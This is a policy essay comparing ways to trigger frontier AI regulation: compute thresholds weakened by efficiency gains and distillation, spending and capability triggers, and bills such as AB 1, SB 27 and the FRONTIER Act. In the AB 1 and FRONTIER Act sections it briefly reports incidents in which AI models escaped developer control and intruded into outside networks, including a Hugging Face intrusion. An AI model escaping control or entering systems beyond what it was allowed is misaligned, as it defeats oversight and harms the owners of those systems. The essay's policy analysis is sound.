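*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found falls of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median near 10-fold, but called the method "quite unreliable". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a fall of about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

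Scher and Ho don't fully trust their own high estimates either. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200, and Ho's is 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50. A commenter who told Scher the method was unreliable, and who thought benchmark scores overstated real progress, still forecast that the least compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the following year. So the disagreement is smaller than the range from 3 to 60 suggests, and much of it arises because the low estimates mostly cover pre-training alone, while the high ones include refinement and learning from stronger models.

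### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula applies the same efficiency gain to every developer at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

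Much of the difference may come from the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's essay puts it at 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold, most of it from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. This is a long extrapolation, since their LSTM experiments stopped short of 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 budgets were around 10^22.

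If these estimates are right, past rates of efficiency gain are a poor guide to how fast today's thresholds will weaken. A series of ever-larger modern models seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but when compared with an ordinary Transformer, its efficiency doubles once and then stops improving. Developers were already using Transformers when lawmakers chose the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, so switching from LSTMs to Transformers can't lower the compute needed for a given capability again.

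Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) also found slow progress at small scale. They combined a training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. The joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about five years. They expect larger models to have gained more from better recipes, and they didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

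I would not conclude from these experiments that thresholds are safe.

The models Scher studied date from after the switch to Transformers, yet the compute needed to reach a given score still fell quickly. Better data and learning from stronger models probably explain much of the drop, and both can keep a capable model below a compute threshold.

Rules for large training runs also do little to slow the research that undermines them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The findings are compatible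 because Barnett counted innovations without weighing how much compute each one saved.

### Bigger budgets and the opposite error

Compute for the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used 2 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^25 a year later. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from two in April 2025 to 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148.

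Rising budgets and rising efficiency cause different errors, so they don't cancel out. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer using the newest methods can train a more capable model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP than a rival using the old methods can with 1.2 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the rival's weaker model.

Efficiency gains may already be weakening compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to McCandlish. Companies also use compute for experiments and serving customers, so high spending doesn't necessarily mean a large training run.

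### Compute spent on answers

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses after training, which is about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 500,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance as much as using about ten times more pre-training compute would have. The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

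The cost of running a model may not deter someone who wants to cause harm. Scher cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them based a duty on the compute used to run models. The comparison leaves out American state laws, but California's SB 53 has the same gap. These rules do regulate models in use, for example through incident reports, but the amount of compute used to run a model doesn't determine whether they cover it.

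Biden's order came closest, with a separate reporting rule for very large computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with very fast networking. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A rule based on a cluster's capacity applies whether the owner trains models on it or runs them, but it reveals little about which model is running or what that model can do.

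A rule based on the compute used to run a model would be harder to enforce than one based on training compute. *Beyond Training* rated 20 possible mechanisms and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy, and people who run a downloaded model on their own machines would escape rules aimed at cloud companies.

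### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", also lets developers build more capable models without raising the compute count. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance while using about 3 percent of the compute.

Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It generates 2 trillion tokens of training text, which a developer adds to 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text to train a student model with 30 billion parameters.

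| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the lessons | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Student's total under the European guidelines | | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Teacher's training, which the guidelines exclude | | 2 × 10^26 |

The distilled student model used about a third of the compute set by the European threshold, but it depends on a teacher model whose training run used twenty times the threshold. Counting the teacher's full training compute toward the student's total would put the student over the threshold, but it would also cover every weak student of a strong model. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act can still apply to a distilled model on the basis of benchmarks and other technical evidence.

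Distillation weakens a compute threshold less at the frontier, because someone must first train the teacher model, and the threshold covers that model if its training takes enough compute. The threshold may therefore still alert regulators to a new capability while failing to cover later copies that take less compute to train. That failure is serious if the danger comes from many people having the capability, but less so if it comes from the most advanced system.

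### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

The best-known critique is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops AI models. *Beyond Training* summarises Hooker as arguing that fixed thresholds wrongly assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk. Small models often outperform much larger ones, and developers can improve a model considerably after training.

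Cohere Labs' *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, adds that models above a threshold may be no riskier than those below it. Regulators could then assign their limited staff to the wrong models and neglect harms that are already happening. The paper recommends considering other ways to select models, thresholds that change over time, and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

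Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that although small models may sometimes beat larger ones, the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so regulators worried about new dangers should look at those models first. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both.

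Hooker's prediction about fixed thresholds has held up better than the claim that the most capable models always use the most compute. McCandlish's disclosure is a counterexample to that claim, at least for a threshold of 10^26. But Hooker's argument is weaker against using compute as a first filter. A first filter only needs a threshold that is low enough to include the right models and that someone has the power to change.

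### Three ways to repair a threshold

Lawmakers could lower the threshold on a schedule, tie it to the largest current training run, or adjust each model's compute for efficiency. To compare these options, suppose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is meant to cover models with a particular dangerous capability. Two years later, the newest methods are nine times as efficient, and the largest run uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The first three models in the table have the capability.

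| Model | Compute used | Equivalent with the old methods | Fixed at 10^26 | Lowered to 1.1 × 10^25 | A tenth of the largest run | Adjusted for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, new methods | 2 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large, old methods | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Small, new methods | 4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered |
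| Small, old methods | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Not covered | False alarm | Not covered | Not covered |

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold on a schedule, which developers could plan for, but the rate is hard to choose. If lawmakers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year and it actually falls tenfold, the threshold will be 37 times too high after three years. If they assume tenfold and the real rate is threefold, it will be 37 times too low. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would then have dropped to 10^23, the level at which Europe begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

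Even a schedule that correctly lowers the threshold to match efficiency gains would eventually cover small developers. If the threshold fell threefold each year, it would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years, and a training run of that size would cost less than $1 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Exempting companies with low revenue would spare most small developers, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

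In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a much stricter regime in which governments ban training above a compute threshold. That threshold also has to fall as methods improve. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which is far more intrusive than asking large companies for reports.

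Tying the threshold to the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. But this threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, the effective compute of a model just below the threshold grows 15-fold a year. After two years, a developer could stay exempt with 225 times the effective compute that would have put it over the threshold at the start.

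A threshold tied to the largest training run also gives one company too much influence. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26, about the compute used to train Grok 4, and the rules would no longer cover nearly every other known model. That developer might not have the best model, if it had used more chips to make up for poor methods.

Adjusting for efficiency classifies all four models in the table correctly, and Heim and Koessler call effective compute "highly promising". But the table treats the efficiency of each developer's methods as known. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If its methods are three times better than the reference, the adjusted total is 6 × 10^25. If they are ten times better, the total is 2 × 10^26, and the model is covered. The developer knows its own methods best and would benefit from the lower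 figure.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the size of an improvement depends on the reference method and the scale of the comparison, so a law would also have to specify both. A developer could test its new methods on small models and truthfully report a small gain, even if they gave a large gain in the full training run. Distilled models are another problem, because part of the gain comes from a teacher model that the developer may not have trained.

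The regulator could instead infer a model's effective compute from its benchmark scores, but that would be a capability test. The main advantage of effective compute over such a test is that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

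## Proposals that combine or replace triggers

A fixed compute threshold misses efficient models, and the methods for adjusting it also have problems. Many recent proposals therefore add other conditions to the threshold or drop it. This section uses three hypothetical companies to compare them.

- **Alder** earns $3 billion a year from AI services and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. Its largest model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is among the best in the world at hacking.
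- **Birch** has 20 employees. It downloaded an open model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and used another 10^23 FLOP to turn it into a customer-service assistant, which keeps most of the original's abilities.
- **Cedar** is a drug company that earns $20 billion a year and spends $2 billion of it on AI research. It used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model on protein and DNA sequences. The model can design new toxins but can't write an email.

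A regulator worried about catastrophes would probably want to cover Alder and Cedar but not Birch. California's SB 53 covers none of them. Alder trained its model with less than 10^26 FLOP, Birch did almost no training itself, and Cedar's model is too specialised to count as a foundation model.

### A low compute threshold followed by tests

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter. If lawmakers did so and set the threshold at the 10^25 FLOP Anthropic proposed, Alder would have to test its model and would presumably find the hacking ability.

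Under this design, a model gets safeguards only if it crosses the threshold and tests then reveal the danger. If the threshold covered 90 percent of dangerous models and the tests detected 80 percent of those, only 72 percent of dangerous models would get safeguards. Regulators can catch some of the rest if they can also order tests of models below the threshold, for example after a warning from an employee.

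Lawmakers can also add a separate condition to cover models that the main trigger is known to miss. New York's RAISE Act originally did this for some distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

The main objection is the number of evaluators required. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If each of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 needed ten evaluators for a year, that would take 330 people. The paper warns that a surge in demand could lead auditors to produce poor work. One remedy it discusses is to let technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, so that evaluators can concentrate on the models that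 matter.

### Triggers attached to companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers as companies, not to individual models. The trigger could be how much a company spends on AI research. A threshold of $1 billion a year would cover Alder, however efficiently it trained its models, but not Birch.

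Rules that apply to a whole company suit many of the duties that lawmakers want to impose, because a company protects its model weights, supervises its agents and handles staff warnings in much the same way for all its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends examining the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm without leaving the company.

A spending threshold misses small companies with dangerous models, and distillation makes such companies more likely. Supporters can reply that other laws still apply to small firms, and that a company needs a lot of money to be the first to reach a new capability. That reply is good if the main worry is new capabilities, but weaker if the main worry is cheap copies of existing models.

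Lawmakers also have to define AI research. The threshold covers Cedar only if the definition includes specialised models as well as general-purpose AI, but it then also covers any large company whose AI just forecasts the weather.

Companies could try to stay below the threshold by recording research costs as something else. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill discussed below, makes this harder by counting affiliates' spending and ignoring how a company records the cost. But it also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

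### A frontier defined by comparison

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets its cutoff at one year behind the best systems. This resembles a test used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which considers a model frontier only if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months.

Suppose the best model scored 60 on a set of benchmarks a year ago and the best one now scores 90. Every general-purpose model that scores at least 60 is then within a year of the frontier, so the definition covers it. If progress had been slower and last year's best had scored 88, the definition would cover only models that score at least 88. The paper acknowledges that this shifting cutoff is a weakness, and says that compute, revenue and spending thresholds are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

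The definition covers Alder's model. It also covers Birch's assistant if the open model behind it is recent enough, though Birch has done little that needs auditing. It doesn't cover Cedar's model, which would score badly on general benchmarks. The paper suggests adding separate thresholds for particular dangers, so that meeting any one of them would bring a system under the rules.

A model can also fall behind the frontier without becoming less dangerous. In two years, Alder's model will be just as good at hacking, though it may be more than a year behind the newest models. Defenders may have better tools by then, which would reduce the danger. That argument is less persuasive for biological weapons, because an old model's advice on making a pathogen would still work.

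In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposed a different definition that would also change over time. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to write a definition based on capabilities that could cause serious harm and update it regularly. The think tank aims to keep the category small because it regards unnecessary coverage as a "compliance tax" on developers of harmless models.

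A definition based on dangerous capabilities would keep covering Alder's model as long as the model was dangerous, unless officials raised the threshold. However, companies would not know what the definition covered until officials had written it, and could not be sure whether it covered a new model until they had tested the model. The proposal also calls for consultation with the private sector. Officials need the companies' expertise, but the companies have an interest in a narrow definition.

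### Incidents that lead to further duties

Lawmakers could also require an outside investigation, a new risk assessment or a shutdown after an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that major releases and serious incidents trigger new reviews.

An incident trigger could cover all three companies without any compute or spending threshold, but only after something had gone wrong. If Birch's assistant broke into a customer's systems, Birch would have to investigate despite its size. To avoid discouraging incident reports, lawmakers could make an outside review automatic but leave a shutdown to a separate decision.

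### California's November 2026 report

The report that Governor Newsom commissioned after the summer's incidents relies mainly on stages of development, incidents and official decisions to trigger rules. The governor's announcement gives no compute or spending threshold for any of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | What would trigger it |
|---|---|
| Baseline safety standards set by the state | Being an AI company |
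| Independent testing and verification | Each stage of training, development and deployment |
| Wider incident reporting | A broader range of safety incidents |
| Immediate shutdown of a model | A state order in an emergency |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | AI that designs its own successors, once the state sets a cap |

The last recommendation uses an activity as the trigger. Unlike a compute threshold, it would still cover a lab that automates its research but trains smaller models. But the activity is hard to define. Engineers at AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments, and the announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". A company could keep one person in the process and argue that the limit didn't apply.

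Baseline standards for every AI company would cover Birch as well as Alder and Cedar. That may be reasonable for simple standards, but a 20-person firm could hardly afford independent testing at every stage. The announcement also mentions two recent laws that could make testing easier to organise. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

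### AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. It would amend SB 53 and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

The heaviest duties would fall on frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office explains in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would put a well-funded start-up with no product in the upper tier.

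| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Upper tier | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million in yearly spending on frontier research |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 24 hours |
| Report if lives are at imminent risk | Within 24 hours | Within 1 hour |
| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state to work inside large developers |
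| Emergency orders | None | The Office of Emergency Services may issue them |

AB 1 would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and would widen the definition of an incident to include the summer's loss-of-control events. State officials could use an emergency order to contain an incident or to disclose information about it.

The wider definition would produce more reports, but probably still a manageable number. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents, besides the Hugging Face intrusion, in which it lost control of models or they got into outside networks. A state office could read 80 reports from one company, especially if it had a way to pick out the most serious.

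Under the lighter tier, a start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to report incidents within a day and assess the model's risks. It would avoid the embedded evaluators if it spent less than $100 million a year on frontier research. This seems a fair compromise, although a small company may struggle to have someone available at all hours to write a report.

Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems. Some critics see such bills as regulatory capture, meaning that rules written for big companies end up protecting them from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. The spending threshold supports this reply, but it would also give a growing company a reason to hesitate before its research spending reached $100 million.

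AB 1's backers include the Assembly's Speaker, who is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is a sponsor. Legislators have not yet considered the bill. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

### SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. Becker said it would apply to the five labs "moving fastest" but did not name them. The labs would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures.

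The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a lab may use for recursive self-improvement, and make the lab wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. It could also require a minimum share of computing power for safety work, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

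A quarterly review happens four times as often as SB 53's yearly one. At METR's estimated doubling time of 129 days, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 7 in a year. The office could also change the limits itself, while the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53.

A cap on the share of computing power a lab can use for self-improvement would not necessarily slow a lab that is growing quickly. Under a 20 percent cap, a lab with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for self-improvement, or 40,000 if it bought another 100,000. The office would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit, which Mowshowitz says the bill may allow.

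Labs could also game the categories. If a lab's researchers use its newest model through the same service as paying customers, the lab might count that work as serving customers. The independent evaluators would have to check what people were using the model for, as well as where it was running.

It is also unclear how the state would decide which five labs are moving fastest. A sixth lab could advance without limits until it overtook one of the five, and a lab might be covered one year and exempt the next without changing anything. However, a comparison between companies, unlike a fixed number, never goes out of date. Alder would be covered only if it were among the top five, and Birch and Cedar almost certainly would not be covered.

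The strongest objection to SB 27 is that it would give an emergency services office the power to slow some of the world's most valuable companies. The bill would limit that power by requiring the office to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options first. Mowshowitz would not have supported a similar bill a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk of fully automated AI research is urgent enough to justify accepting that danger. Readers who expect slower AI progress have less reason to accept it.

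SB 27 is at the same early stage as AB 1. Another group of bills introduced that day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create federal duties in three tiers. It keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds two financial tests for the upper tiers.

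| Tier | Finances over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | Report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with a report at least every six months |

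The bill uses incidents and capabilities as further triggers for very large developers. After a critical safety incident, the government may order an extra assessment. If new information or an unexpected capability invalidates the verifier's earlier conclusions, the verifier must file a new report within seven days. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

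The incident definition is also broader than California's current one, since losing control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion if any of the models responsible took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

All of this depends on the compute threshold. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill's thresholds as adjustable as technology evolves. The official in charge would have to review them at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill would only allow the government to raise it.

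The restriction protects small developers from an official who wants to regulate everyone, but the financial tests already protect them from the heavier duties, and Congress could set a minimum below which no official may lower the threshold. As written, the bill would not cover Alder, even though Alder spends $6 billion on AI research every three years.

The emergency power would follow a more orderly process than the export controls of June 2026 did. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, describe the circumstances behind it and say what would end the order. A final order would also have to include a written statement of the facts and reasons, which Lutnick did not give Anthropic.

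The power would still leave much to the Secretary's judgement, since the bill doesn't say how likely or imminent a disaster must be. It would also apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5 was among the Claude models below that threshold, officials could not have used this power against it and might have turned to export controls again.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the group behind the bill. The House referred it to two committees after its introduction on 23 July 2026. White wrote in December that Congress seemed unable to compromise on AI rules. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will die and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

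### Which companies each proposal covers

| Proposal | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, then tests | Covered | Not covered, if only its own training counts | Not covered |
| Companies spending over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Not covered | Covered if specialised AI counts |
| General-purpose AI within a year of the best | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
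| Duties after an incident, for any company | After an incident | After an incident | After an incident |
| AB 1 | Covered, in the upper tier | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| SB 27 | Only if it is among the five | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Cedar is the hardest case because only a company-based trigger covers it in advance, and only if lawmakers define AI research broadly. A separate threshold for biological models, like the 10^23 FLOP in Biden's revoked order, would cover Cedar directly, but it would also cover many university laboratories. Adding a spending test would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small laboratory that trained a dangerous model.
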